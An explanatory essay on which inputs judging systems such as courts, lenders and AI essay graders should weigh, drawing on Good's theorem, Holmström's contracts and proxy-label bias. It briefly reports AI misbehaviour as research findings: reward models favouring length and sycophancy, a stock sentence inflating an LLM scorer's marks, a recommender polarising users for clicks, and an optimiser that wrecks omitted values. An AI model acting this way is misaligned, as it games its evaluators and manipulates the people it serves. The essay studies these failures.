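# Should a judging system weigh everything it can observe? Permitted, forbidden and unlisted inputs in law and machine learning

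## The question and its terms

A judging system is any person, institution or model that turns observations about a case into a score or a verdict. Examples include courts, lenders, admissions committees and essay-marking software. Each ought to decide by certain criteria but can observe much more than those criteria cover. A judge sees the defendant's clothes, for example, and a lender's database holds the applicant's postcode. Whether a judging system should weigh everything it can observe is an old question in the law of evidence and a newer one in statistics and machine learning.

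Suppose a foundation awards scholarships based on a short essay. Its published criteria are accuracy, argument and clarity, and a model marks the essays. The foundation's engineers trained the model on several years of essays and the marks human readers had given them. Each essay's file also included its length, formatting and submission time, and the writer's name and school. Nobody instructed the model to use or ignore these extras, and it uses whatever helps to predict the marks.

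Universities already do something close to this. Virginia Tech (2025) announced that one human reader and one AI reviewer would score each applicant's essays on a 12-point scale, and that a second human would step in if the two scores differed by more than two points. Fortune (2025) reported that the university had trained the model on past applicants' essays and the scoring guide. University staff still make the admissions decisions. The names and schools in the scholarship file are invented.

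### The parts of a judging system

A feature, or input, is any observable property of a case that could affect the verdict. An essay's word count and the strength of its argument are both features. Accuracy, argument and clarity are listed features because they appear in the foundation's criteria. Length, formatting, name, school and submission time are unlisted. A rubric is a written list of criteria that a judge must apply.

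The target is whatever the system is meant to assess, which for the foundation is the quality of the essay. Nobody can record quality directly, so the training data contain past readers' marks instead. These marks are a proxy label, an outcome that a model learns to predict in place of the target. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) discusses a well-known case from criminal justice. Tools that estimate the risk of future offending learn from arrests and convictions, since official records omit unreported crimes. Label bias is a systematic difference between the proxy label and the target, and it can turn an informative extra input into a harmful one.

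A proxy feature is an allowed input that carries information about a forbidden one, as postcode often does about race. Prose style can also be a proxy feature. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research on automated essay scoring in which language models picked up demographic cues from the way people wrote, with no demographic labels in the data. A foundation that deletes the names from its essays may therefore leave in much of the demographic information the names carried.

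Two kinds of judging model recur in work on AI. Developers train a reward model on human preferences between pairs of answers, and then use its scores to train another model. In the usual formulation, which Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, set out, the reward model gives each answer a number r, and the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

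P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts r until the recorded preferences come out as probable as possible. The formula mentions neither length nor flattery, yet standard reward models can end up giving higher scores to longer answers and more sycophantic ones. An LLM judge, by contrast, is a large language model that someone has prompted to grade or compare answers, often with a rubric in the prompt. It may never have seen a past mark for the task.

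### How a model comes to weigh something nobody chose

The scholarship model can learn to prefer some surnames even if nobody was prejudiced or made a coding error. Training typically minimizes the average squared difference between predicted and recorded marks. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) point out in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* that the best prediction under that rule is the expected label, here the expected mark, given the inputs. Suppose an input distinguishes two groups of essays that match on every other input. If the groups' average recorded marks differ, the best predictions differ by the same amount, so the model gives that input weight.

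Surnames are one such input. Pei, Wang and Li (2023), in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, studied marks from one large American university, where the grading software presents students' work in alphabetical order. Graders gave lower marks to work they marked later. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Keeping up with the Joneses?* (2024) reports that, compared with random ordering, students with surnames from A to E gained about 0.3 points out of 100 and those with surnames late in the alphabet lost about 0.3. Among the roughly 5% of graders who worked from Z to A, the gap reversed, which is good evidence that the order of marking caused it, rather than some difference between the students.

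If the foundation's readers also worked alphabetically, and their marks drifted by the same amount, identical essays by an Adams and a Young would on average receive marks 0.6 points apart. A model trained on those marks to minimise squared error would reproduce the difference if it were given surnames. It would then apply the tired readers' error to every future Young, regardless of when or in what order the essays were marked.

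The weight a model gives a feature also depends on how its error is measured. Ashurst and colleagues imagine a hiring test that 51% of mathematics graduates and 49% of statistics graduates pass. Among the applicants, 80% of the men studied mathematics and 80% of the women studied statistics. Suppose a model is given each applicant's degree but not their gender. If it is trained to minimize squared error, it predicts pass probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and the average gap between men and women is 1.2 percentage points, the same as in the actual results. If it is trained instead to maximize the number of correct pass-or-fail predictions, it does best by predicting that every mathematics graduate will pass and every statistics graduate will fail, which widens the gap to 60 points.

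### Three senses of relevance

People who defend using a feature tend to call it relevant, which can mean three different things. A feature has predictive relevance if knowing it helps forecast the target, causal relevance if it helps bring the target about, and normative relevance if it is a proper reason for the verdict.

A feature can predict an outcome without causing it. *Testing for Feature Relevance* (2017) lists the ways a feature can be predictive: it may lie on the causal path to the outcome, be an effect of something on that path, or share a cause with something on it. The writer's school could be predictive in the last way. If well-off parents pay both for certain schools and for many books at home, the school will predict good essays even if it does nothing to improve its students' writing.

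Length has the longest record of any feature in marking. Ellis Page, a pioneer of computer essay marking, found that it correlates strongly with human ratings, and *Is getting the right answer just about choosing the right words?* (2014) warns that a system relying on such surface features will fail on answers where they no longer accompany quality. A recent experiment with LLM judges shows that judges can score longer answers higher without rewarding length itself. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question scored higher with all six judges, with median rank correlations between +0.60 and +0.74. The judges were rewarding coverage, since the longer answer to a question usually covered more of the rubric's points. The answers came from two families of writers, one averaging about 230 characters and the other about 520, yet the families' mean scores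 were practically equal, at 0.875 and 0.868.

A more direct test is to change the length of an answer without changing its content. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, did this with 545 answers from a test of personal and professional skills, using an LLM-based system that scored them from 1 to 5. Adding a restatement of the question's scenario made the answers 77% longer and moved the mean score from 3.11 to 3.12. Repeating the whole answer lowered the mean to 2.82. Walsh and Ivan work for the company that built the system, but they also report a less flattering result. Adding one stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental raised the mean to 3.28.

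A feature can also cause the proxy label without being causally relevant to the target. In the Michigan data, surname initials affected the marks through the grading order, but they did not affect the work itself.

A feature can affect the target without being a proper reason. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades from their high school and gender. In the paper's model, race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the quality of the student's education and so the grades. The paper still treats the prediction's dependence on race, through the school, as a fault to design out. The foundation might reach a similar view for a simpler reason. A school with small classes may well produce better writers, but what it taught them should show in the essay, which is what the foundation promised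 to mark.

Whether a feature should count depends on the decision being made. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) accepts postcode as a legitimate input for pricing flood insurance but not for judging a university applicant's merit. Spelling and sentence structure count in a test of writing, but Walsh and Ivan treat them as irrelevant in their test, which is meant to measure teamwork and problem-solving. A feature can also be an improper reason for a decision even if it predicts accurately. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) observes that protected traits are sometimes relevant to a decision-maker's purposes and that the law still condemns their use.

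The converse case, in which a proper reason for a mark does little to predict it, gets less attention. Clarity is a proper reason for a high mark because the foundation says so. If past readers skimmed, clarity may hardly predict their marks, in which case a model trained on those marks will give it little weight.

Some disagreement about which reasons are proper may be disagreement about facts. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) studied which features people think it fair to use in predicting criminal risk, and treated properties such as reliability, relevance and causing the outcome as separate grounds for that judgment. People's judgments seemed to differ more because they disagreed about which features had these properties than because they weighed the properties differently. That is somewhat encouraging, but people can agree on how to weigh reasons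 and still weigh them badly.

### What the system pursues and what it may look at

A judging system's objective is the quantity its designers set it to maximise, or the error they set it to minimise. Its evidence is the set of inputs it may use. A feature can be missing from either, and the two omissions are easy to confuse.

Suppose the foundation values originality but left it out of the criteria, and past readers did not reward it. The model has the full text, so it has ample evidence of originality, but its training error does not depend on originality. More data of the same kind will not help, so the foundation has to add originality to the objective. If the foundation instead objects that the model raises the scores of essays from famous schools, the obvious remedy is to remove information about the school from the evidence.

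Everitt and colleagues give an example of each repair. For the grade predictor, they remove the high school from the inputs. Their other example is a recommender system that is rewarded for clicks and can get more of them by showing users polarising posts that make their behaviour easier to predict. They change this system's objective to reward the clicks that a separate model of the user's original preferences would predict, so the system gains nothing by altering the user's opinions.

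Leaving something out of an objective does the most damage when a system optimises that objective hard. *Law Informs Code* (2022) quotes Stuart Russell as saying that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a version of this. Their robot has limited resources to increase the attributes in its objective, and it can free up more by reducing the attributes left out. Each further unit of resources adds less value through the included attributes, while the losses from the omitted ones continue. Under their conditions, total human utility falls without limit.

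The philosopher Neth has objected that this result covers only objectives that omit an attribute entirely, while a simplified objective might give every attribute some weight. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) addresses this objection and gives a condition under which even an objective sensitive to every attribute can lead to the worst outcome. Adding originality to the foundation's list would therefore be a start, but how much weight it gets also matters.

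Removing evidence does not change the objective. In Everitt and colleagues' example, once the grade predictor no longer receives high school as an input, its predictions stop responding to race. But information about race would now improve its accuracy, so if another input carried that information, training would put weight on it.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2023), in *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, conclude that designers should sometimes fix the objective and leave the inputs alone. They imagine an employer who hires to maximise D × Q × W, where D is 1 for a hire and 0 otherwise, Q is quality of work and W is hours worked. Parental leave reduces hours, so the employer gains by guessing from an applicant's age and gender who will take leave, even if no application form mentions it. They replace W with W − E(W | S), the difference between the hours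 worked and the hours expected given the amount of leave S. Including leave in the objective this way removes the employer's incentive to guess it, whereas a ban on asking about leave would restrict the evidence but keep the incentive.

### Three kinds of rule

The foundation could govern its model's inputs in three ways. A block list forbids listed inputs, such as names and schools, and allows the rest. A permit list allows only listed inputs, in this case accuracy, argument and clarity. Under open discretion, the foundation lists nothing and lets the judge decide how to weigh the inputs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues call the machine-learning form of open discretion the "kitchen sink" approach, in which the designer supplies all available data and expects training to discard whatever does not help.

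The rules differ in how they treat features that nobody foresaw. Suppose the essay files turn out to record how many minutes each writer had the document open. A block list lets the model use this feature until somebody adds it to the list. A permit list excludes it until somebody justifies including it. Open discretion lets the model use it if it improves the predictions.

A rule that excludes an input needs a means of enforcement. One option is blinding, which removes the feature before the judge sees the case. The other is to let the judge see the feature and ask them to disregard it. Either method succeeds if the verdict would stay the same when only that feature changed, a property called counterfactual invariance. One can test for it by holding an essay fixed and varying what the judge learns about its writer. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes an experiment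 by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5, a model long since superseded, gave the same piece of writing different scores depending on the student's stated race, social class and type of school.

Blinding would have dealt with those stated details, since the essay can be read without them. It is harder to see how blinding would deal with length. A judge has to read the text to assess its clarity, and doing so exposes the judge to its length, style and vocabulary, whether or not the permit list mentions them.

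## Why more information should help a decision-maker

Block lists, permit lists and blinding all keep information from the judge. An old argument holds that this can only make decisions worse, because a judge can always ignore an input she finds useless. The statistician I. J. Good put the argument in its standard form, a short theorem, in 1967. Anyone who wants to bar an input to improve decisions therefore has to show which of the theorem's premises fails. The theorem does not apply to the separate objection that an input is an improper reason for a decision, however well it predicts.

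### Using all the evidence

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that anyone estimating a probability should use all the available evidence, a rule he called the principle of total evidence. Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic inference and the concept of total evidence*, gives an example of inferences that break this rule because each uses only part of what we know about a man's age to predict how long he will live. Taken together, their premises put him between 55 and 60. Schurz (2025) notes in *The requirement of total evidence* that when the prediction is about one individual, the principle means placing them in the narrowest relevant group for which we have evidence. One can leave out evidence that does not change the probability.

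An essay submitted at three in the morning by a pupil of a particular school belongs to a much narrower group than essays in general. If essays in that group tend to be better or worse, the principle requires the scholarship foundation to take that into account. People can rarely follow the principle exactly. Suppes remarks that if Jones were a personal acquaintance, we might find it impossible to set out everything we knew about him. This problem doesn't arise for a model with a fixed list of inputs, because the list already sets out everything the model has to weigh.

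Good thought his theorem established Carnap's principle. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, reply that he conflated two rules, one about basing beliefs on the evidence already in hand and one about seeking more evidence when it is free. Graves (1989) makes a similar distinction. The second rule applies to a blinded judge, because the school's name is in the file but the judge has not seen it, and somebody has to decide whether to show it.

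### Good's theorem

Suppose an employer must accept or reject each candidate for a job. Half the candidates are good. Accepting a good one is worth 10, accepting a bad one is worth −12, and rejecting anyone is worth 0. With no other information, accepting a candidate is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12 = −1 on average, so the employer should reject everybody and get 0.

Suppose a free test labels each candidate "good" or "bad" and is right 70% of the time for both kinds of candidate. Of those labelled "good", 70% are good, so accepting one is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 12 = 3.4. Of those labelled "bad", only 30% are good, so accepting one is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 12 = −5.4. Each label comes up half the time.

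| | "Good" reading | "Bad" reading | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 3.4 | −5.4 | −1 |
| Reject | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better of the two | 3.4 | 0 | 1.7 |

An employer who chooses before seeing the test must pick one row, and the better row averages 0. An employer who chooses after seeing it can take the better entry in each column, and those entries average 1.7.

The general proof compares the same two quantities. Write P(s) for the probability of state s (here, that the candidate is good or bad), U(a, s) for the value of act a in state s, and e for a possible result of the observation. Choosing now is worth

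max over a of Σₛ P(s) U(a, s).

The probability of each state is its average over the possible results, P(s) = Σₑ P(e) P(s | e). Let g(a, e) = P(e) Σₛ P(s | e) U(a, s), which is the part of act a's expected value that comes from cases with result e. Substituting gives

value of choosing now = max over a of Σₑ g(a, e).

Someone who waits for the result picks the best act for that result, so

value of choosing after = Σₑ (max over a of g(a, e)).

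Let a* be the best act to choose now. For every result e, the largest g(a, e) is at least g(a*, e), because a* is one of the available acts. Summing over all results shows that the value of choosing after seeing the result is at least Σₑ g(a*, e), which is the value of choosing now. The two values are equal only if one act is best for every result.

A decision-maker who receives extra information can always ignore it and choose as they would have without it. The statistician L. J. Savage made this point in the 1950s, in a passage Wheeler quotes in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*: "the person is free to ignore the observation." Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the theorem in the 1920s, on two unpublished manuscript pages that Skyrms describes in *The Value of Knowledge*.

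Ahmed and Salow offer an analogy in *Don't Look Now*. Suppose a government wants to maximise total net income and can either impose one tax regime on the whole United States or choose the best regime for each state. Choosing state by state can't do worse, since the government could still give every state the regime that is best for the country. Each state corresponds to a possible result of an observation.

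An unreliable test does no harm to an employer who knows how reliable it is. If the test were right half the time, accepting would be worth −1 whatever the reading, so the employer would still reject everyone and get 0. A test that is right 52% of the time carries some information but is also worth 0, because accepting on a "good" reading beats rejecting only if the test is right more than about 54.5% of the time (12/22). If the test were right 30% of the time, an employer who knew this could reverse its readings and get 1.7, the same as with the original test.

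The guarantee applies only to expected value. With the 70% test, three in ten accepted candidates still turn out to be bad, and the employer loses 12 on each.

In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye explains the benefit in terms of plans. Without the test, the employer can only plan to accept everyone or reject everyone. With the test, the employer can also plan to follow the result or do the opposite. Ye argues that more evidence is preferable for anyone who is certain to follow whichever plan looked best in advance.

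This version of the argument suits machine learning well, because a trained model is a plan, fixed in advance, for turning inputs into scores. Adding an input enlarges the set of possible plans and removes none, since the new input can have a weight of zero. Measured by training error, the best plan in the larger set is therefore at least as good as the best in the smaller one. This is the reasoning behind the "kitchen sink" approach.

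### What belongs in a contract

Good's employer judges candidates whose quality is already fixed. An employer who sets pay has a different problem, because the pay scheme affects how hard people work. *Moral hazard and observability*, by the economist Bengt Holmström (1979), examines which signals such a scheme should use.

In the basic model, a worker privately chooses how much effort to make. The employer sees only the result, x, which depends on both effort and luck. Paying for results encourages effort, but it also exposes the worker to luck, and a worker who dislikes risk has to be paid more to put up with it. Suppose the employer could also observe some other signal, y. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), his Nobel lecture, Holmström states the answer, which he credits to Steven Shavell as well as himself. The signal is valuable if and only if it carries information about what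 the worker did beyond what x already reveals. Economists call this the informativeness principle. The signal is worthless exactly when the joint probability density of x and y, given effort e, can be split into two factors:

f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) h(y | x).

The second factor does not contain e, so once the employer knows x, the probability of any particular y does not depend on effort.

When effort is either high or low, pay under the best contract depends on how likely the observed outcome is under high effort relative to low effort. The worker gets more than the fixed wage that would share risk best if the outcome is likelier under high effort, and less if it is likelier under low effort. The employer in the model already knows that the worker will choose high effort, because the contract makes that the worker's best choice, yet the best contract still sets pay as though the employer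 were using the outcome to find out.

A contract can make some use of even a noisy signal, because pay can change by as little as a penny. The employer choosing candidates had only two options, and the 52% test was useless because it never changed which one was better.

The principle can also exclude information that looks relevant. Suppose a householder's precautions affect whether a burglary happens but not how much the burglars take. Holmström shows that the insurer should charge a fixed deductible for any burglary and pay the rest of the loss, because the amount stolen provides no further evidence about the precautions.

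Information about things a worker can't control can also help in judging that worker. If a whole sales team has a bad year, the team's figures help show how much of one salesperson's shortfall was bad luck. The usual rule in accounting is that people should answer only for what they can control. Holmström interprets this rule as a call to use the most informative measure available, which may include other people's results.

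The original result assumes that the worker is averse to risk, that both sides agree on the odds, and that the worker acts before luck is known. The 1979 derivation also relies on a mathematical shortcut, the first-order approach, which checks only that the worker would not gain from a small change in effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) gives a new condition for cases where larger changes matter.

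A more practical limitation is that the model treats effort as a single quantity, while real jobs have several parts. Holmström warns that comparing colleagues can damage cooperation or lead them to collude. He also advises against fully removing the effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay, since that would distort their investment decisions. In both cases, using the signal to set pay may do harm even if the signal is informative about effort.

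### Testing the premises

Good's proof is valid, so any exception must break one of its premises. The easiest to break is that the observation is free. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* lists four such cases. In one, someone is choosing between a crime novel and a biography. If they first learn who the villain is, the novel is spoiled and they end up with the biography. Bradley and Steele discuss a similar case and answer that the information was not free. Learning the ending makes a whodunnit less worth reading, so it changes the value of one of the options.

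Wheeler describes this as the usual defence of the theorem. On this view, every apparent exception contains a hidden cost, and the ordinary theory handles it once that cost is included. The defence works for the novel, but Bradley and Steele point out that it becomes empty if it is extended to every case, because "free evidence" would then just mean evidence that one would not pay to avoid. They keep Good's narrower meaning, under which learning the evidence changes neither the options nor the value of their outcomes.

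The observation must also not change the facts. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until it is needed, but uses it up by lighting it to make sure it is dry. Employers can make the same mistake by using an assessment so long that the best candidates withdraw.

More information can also hurt a decision-maker when other people react to her having it. Wheeler sets out a game devised by Martin Osborne in which two players don't know which of two situations they are in. If neither finds out, the second player chooses a safe option and each gets 2. If the second player learns the situation, she will be tempted by an option that gives her more and the first player nothing. The first player knows she has this information, so he changes his own move to protect himself, and she gets at most 1.5. She could promise to ignore what she has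 learned, but he would have no reason to believe her. A judge may be in the same position when candidates know what the judge looks at.

Good also assumes that the decision-maker has precise beliefs. Bradley and Steele imagine ten black and ten white marbles divided in some unknown way between two urns, with ten marbles in each. A coin toss selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 or loses 1. Before you learn which urn was selected, you know the chance of black is one half, so the bet is worth 1. Once you learn which urn it is, the chance could be anything from 0 to 1, because you have no idea how many of its marbles are black, and the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. Philosophers call this widening of the range "dilation".

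Under a cautious decision rule that judges each option by its lowest expected value, a person will refuse the bet after learning which urn it is, and get 0. If they foresee this, they would pay up to 1 not to be told. Grünwald and Halpern likewise argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that people who represent uncertainty by a set of probabilities are sometimes better off ignoring even relevant information.

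*Is Ignorance Bliss?*, a 2008 paper by Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld, examines when ignorance is worth paying for. In a passage that Neth quotes in *Rational Aversion to Information*, they say that standard Bayesian decision theory with a single, well-behaved probability distribution is the only theory they know of that never requires or permits people to pay to avoid free data. Some philosophers count this in its favour. Bradley and Steele would rather keep imprecise beliefs, represented by a set of probabilities, and change the rule for acting on them so that it excludes an option only when some other option is better on every probability in the set. They prove that under this rule it is always permissible to look at free data, though it may also be permissible to pay to avoid it.

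The exception most relevant to marking essays concerns updating. Good assumes that choosers are certain they will conditionalise, meaning that after learning e they will adopt the probabilities they previously assigned on the supposition of e. Neth argues that nobody should be certain of this. Suppose Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin whose bias she does not know. If the first toss comes up heads, she should think heads has a two-thirds chance on the second, which gives a bet that wins or loses 1 an expected value of 1/3. But she may overreact, become 90% confident, and take a larger bet that wins 2 or loses 10. By her current probabilities, that bet has an expected value of −2. If she thinks the chance of overreacting is above 1/7, she should prefer not to see the first toss.

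Looking has no hidden cost in this example, since the bets and their payoffs are the same whether or not Ann looks. Neth explains blind grading the same way, since a teacher who knows that George got an A on his last paper may give that grade too much weight as evidence about his current one. The employer can also lose by overestimating a signal that is free, truthful and slightly informative. Suppose the test is right only 52% of the time, but the employer believes it is right 70% of the time and accepts everyone with a "good" reading. Each acceptance is then worth 0.52 × 10 − 0.48 × 12 = −0.56, and the policy as a whole is worth −0.28, whereas rejecting everyone would have been worth 0.

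A less obvious premise is that people can tell what they have learned. Ye gives a small version of a case from Ahmed and Salow, with an unmarked clock whose hand points to one of four positions. From a distance, you can rule out only the position opposite the hand. If the hand is at 1, you are left with 4, 1 and 2, so you become two-thirds confident that the number is even when it is odd. The same error occurs at every position, so looking guarantees a loss for anyone who will bet on odd or even at that level of confidence. Ahmed and Salow accept that this description of the evidence is disputed, since many people think you can always tell what your evidence is.

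The theorem also depends on ranking options by expected utility in the standard way. Ye shows that it can fail for people who give extra weight to bad outcomes. Skyrms shows that it fails under evidential decision theory, which values an act partly for what it indicates about the world. Both results are important in philosophy but have little bearing on a model trained to minimise average error.

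Lastly, the person who gets the information has to want the right thing. Skyrms's extreme case is a compulsive loser who updates perfectly and then picks the worst act, but ordinary favouritism is enough to make information harmful to an employer. Suppose a recruiter gains 1 by accepting a friend and loses 1, in trouble and paperwork, by accepting a stranger. A quarter of the candidates are his friends, and they are no better or worse than the others. If he cannot see names, he loses 0.5 on average by accepting a candidate, so he rejects everyone and the employer gets 0. If he can see names, he accepts his friends and gains 0.25 per candidate on average. The employer loses 1 on each friend accepted, or 0.25 per candidate. The theorem still holds for the recruiter, because the information helped him. As Neth notes, Good recognised in 1974 that the argument does not work when one is deciding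 whether somebody else should learn more.

### Where a trained judging system departs from the theorem

In some respects a model is closer to Good's ideal chooser than a person is. An extra input usually takes little computation to process, it arrives as a definite value, and the model produces a single score. A system that predicts tomorrow's rain from satellite images also comes close to meeting the remaining premises, because the rain gauge records what the system is meant to predict and the forecast does not affect the weather.

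The scholarship model is in a weaker position because it has to estimate how much each input matters from a limited number of past essays. It can therefore give weight to a coincidence, much as Ann might make too much of one toss. Neth points out that AI agents can malfunction too, and so cannot be certain of updating correctly. A pattern that was real among past applicants may also have disappeared among new ones. More data helps with coincidences, but it does not help much if the applicants have changed. The model itself may cause this change, if applicants discover that it favours long essays and start writing longer ones.

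The premise that the decision-maker has the right goal fails even with unlimited data and applicants who never change. The foundation decides which inputs the model may use, but the model is trained only to match past readers' marks. The foundation is therefore in the same position as the employer with the recruiter. Surnames can help the model match tired readers' marks, as the theorem implies, while making its scores a worse guide to the quality of the essays.

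## How extra inputs mislead a system trained on a stand-in for its goal

A writer's surname has no connection with the quality of an essay, so it is easy to reject as an input. Most inputs are harder to judge because they carry some information about both the proxy label and the target. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues worked out when such an input makes a model worse at its real task, even with unlimited training data. One of them, the law professor Julian Nyarko, illustrates the "kitchen-sink" approach they oppose in Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in ‘Kitchen Sink’ Approaches to Data* (2024). Under that approach, if the data show that sunspots, shoe size or the price of coffee predict reoffending, researchers should want to use them.

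### The exclusion theorem

Let Y be the target and Y′ the proxy label. Let X stand for the inputs that the model will use in any case, and Z for the input, or group of inputs, in question. The theorem compares two models that both predict the proxy label with the smallest possible squared error. The simple model's prediction, Ŷ(X), is the average of Y′ among cases with the same X. The complex model's prediction, Ŷ(X, Z), is the average of Y′ among cases with the same X and the same Z. Theorem 1 gives the difference between their errors on the target:

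E[(Ŷ(X, Z) − Y)²] − E[(Ŷ(X) − Y)²] = {E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)]} − 2 E[Cov(Ŷ(X, Z), Y | X)].

Here E is an average over all cases, Var is variance, Cov is covariance, and the vertical bar means "among cases that share". The left side is positive if adding Z makes predictions of the target worse. The part in braces is the amount by which adding Z reduces the error on the proxy label. This amount is never negative and has a plus sign, so any improvement on the proxy label makes predictions of the target worse unless the last term offsets it. The last term depends on whether, among cases with the same X, the complex model gives higher scores to those with higher target values.

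This is because adding Z gives different predictions to cases that used to get the same one. The error falls if these differences follow the target closely enough, but rises if they are unrelated to it.

The corollary covers a single input Z that the complex model uses linearly, so that Ŷ(X, Z) = f(X) + cZ for some function f and nonzero weight c. Designers should leave Z out if, given the other inputs X, it has no correlation with the target, or if it correlates with the target and the proxy label in opposite directions.

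An input can do harm without meeting the corollary's condition. In the linear case, the right side of the theorem simplifies to

c × {E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)] − 2 E[Cov(Y, Z | X)]},

and c has the same sign as the first covariance. Suppose both covariances are positive. Adding Z then helps only if its covariance with the target is more than half its covariance with the proxy label. Below that level, Z points in the right direction, but the model gives it a weight that suits the proxy label and is much too large for the target.

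### Arrests and offending, worked by hand

The paper's main example is a model of arrests and criminal behaviour with five variables: the level of policing in a person's neighbourhood, their past and future behaviour, and their past and future arrests. A risk score can use neighbourhood and past arrests. It is trained to predict future arrests, but it is meant to predict future behaviour. Every variable has mean 0 and variance 1, so a value of 1 means one standard deviation above average.

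Suppose neighbourhood and behaviour each affect arrests with a strength of 0.4, past and future behaviour have a correlation of 0.4, and neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour. The numbers that follow are an illustration based on the paper's model, not results from the paper.

The covariance between two variables in this model is the product of the strengths along each path that connects them, summed over all such paths. Past arrests connect to future behaviour through past behaviour, which gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. They connect to future arrests through behaviour (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064) and through neighbourhood (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16), for a total of 0.224. Neighbourhood has a covariance of 0.4 with arrests in each period and 0 with behaviour.

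The simple model predicts 0.224 × past arrests. Its squared error is 1 − 0.224² = 0.950 on future arrests and 1 + 0.224² − 2 × 0.224 × 0.16 = 0.978 on future behaviour.

The complex model's weights are

past arrests: (0.224 − 0.4 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.4²) = 0.076

neighbourhood: (0.4 − 0.224 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.4²) = 0.370.

Its predictions have a variance of 0.1649, so its error on future arrests is 1 − 0.1649 = 0.835. Their covariance with future behaviour is only 0.0122, so the error on behaviour is 1 + 0.1649 − 2 × 0.0122 = 1.140.

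| | Past arrests only | Past arrests and neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on future arrests | 0.950 | 0.835 |
| Squared error on future behaviour | 0.978 | 1.140 |
| Correlation of score with future behaviour | 0.16 | 0.03 |

Predicting the average for everybody would give an error of 1, so the simple model is slightly better than no model and the complex model is worse. The complex score has a correlation of 0.985 with neighbourhood, so it almost entirely measures where people live. A developer who could check the complex model only against arrest records would see a clear improvement.

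This happens because past arrests are a collider, a variable with two or more causes, in this case behaviour and policing. Neighbourhood and behaviour are unrelated in the population as a whole, but related among people with the same arrest record. Someone in a heavily policed area needs to offend less to build up a given record than someone in a lightly policed one. Given the record, heavy policing is therefore evidence of less past offending, and so of less future offending. It still predicts more future arrests, because the police will still be there. Given past arrests, neighbourhood has a covariance of +0.310 with future arrests and −0.064 with future behaviour, which meets the corollary's condition.

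Two people might both have arrest records one standard deviation above average. One lives where policing is one standard deviation heavier than average, and the other lives where it is one standard deviation lighter than average.

| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Score from past arrests only | 0.224 | 0.224 |
| Score from past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.446 | −0.293 |
| Expected future behaviour | 0.114 | 0.267 |

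The simple score cannot tell them apart. The complex score separates them widely and puts them in the wrong order.

Neighbourhood contains useful information about behaviour. A model trained on behaviour would give it a small negative weight, −0.076, and using it would lower the model's error from 0.974 to 0.970. Good's theorem holds for that model. The model trained on arrests, however, gives neighbourhood a large positive weight.

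Adding neighbourhood can raise the error even when neighbourhood affects behaviour. With the other strengths unchanged, it does so until that effect reaches about 0.38, almost as strong as the direct effect on arrests. The two conditional correlations have opposite signs only until the effect reaches about 0.09, so a designer who checked only for opposite signs would miss most of the harmful range.

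### What happened with real records

Research suggests that arrests depend on place as well as conduct. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite work in Seattle which found that concentrated policing led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. They also cite a study that used mobile phone movements to measure speeding and found that ticketing varied between neighbourhoods even after allowing for how much people sped.

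Their first case study uses 25,918 cases of people arrested for a felony in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. The simple model predicts rearrest from age and number of past arrests. The complex model adds whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The rearrests are real, but nobody knows who went on to offend, so the researchers simulated it. They set each person's probability of a future offence to

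σ(−1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρZ),

where σ is the logistic function, Z is 1 for an arrest in a heavily policed district and 0 otherwise, and ρ is the assumed link between district and offending among people of the same age and record. They then varied ρ from −2 to 2. To compare the models, they measured how often each gave a higher score to a random person who offended than to a random person who did not. The simple model did better when ρ was negative, and the complex model did better when ρ was sufficiently positive.

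This is a useful test of how much depends on the assumption, but it cannot show whether that county should use location. That depends on ρ, which the county's records do not contain.

The health-care study has better evidence about the target. US health systems offer extra care to patients with complex needs, and some choose these patients with software that predicts future medical costs. Black patients tend to have less access to care, and so lower costs, than equally sick white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues had already shown that the software therefore selected fewer of them. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used data released from that research to train two models to predict costs. The complex model had 150 inputs. The simple one had 128, all describing current health, and left out past costs and demographic details. They then counted how many of the patients each model selected had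 at least three chronic diseases in the following year.

The 128-input model found more of these high-need patients and enrolled more Black patients at every capacity the researchers tried. Both models learned from the same proxy label, so the gain came entirely from removing inputs. The released data are synthetic, to protect patients' privacy, but were designed to approximate the statistical relationships in the originals. The researchers removed 22 inputs together, so the comparison doesn't show which of them worsened the results.

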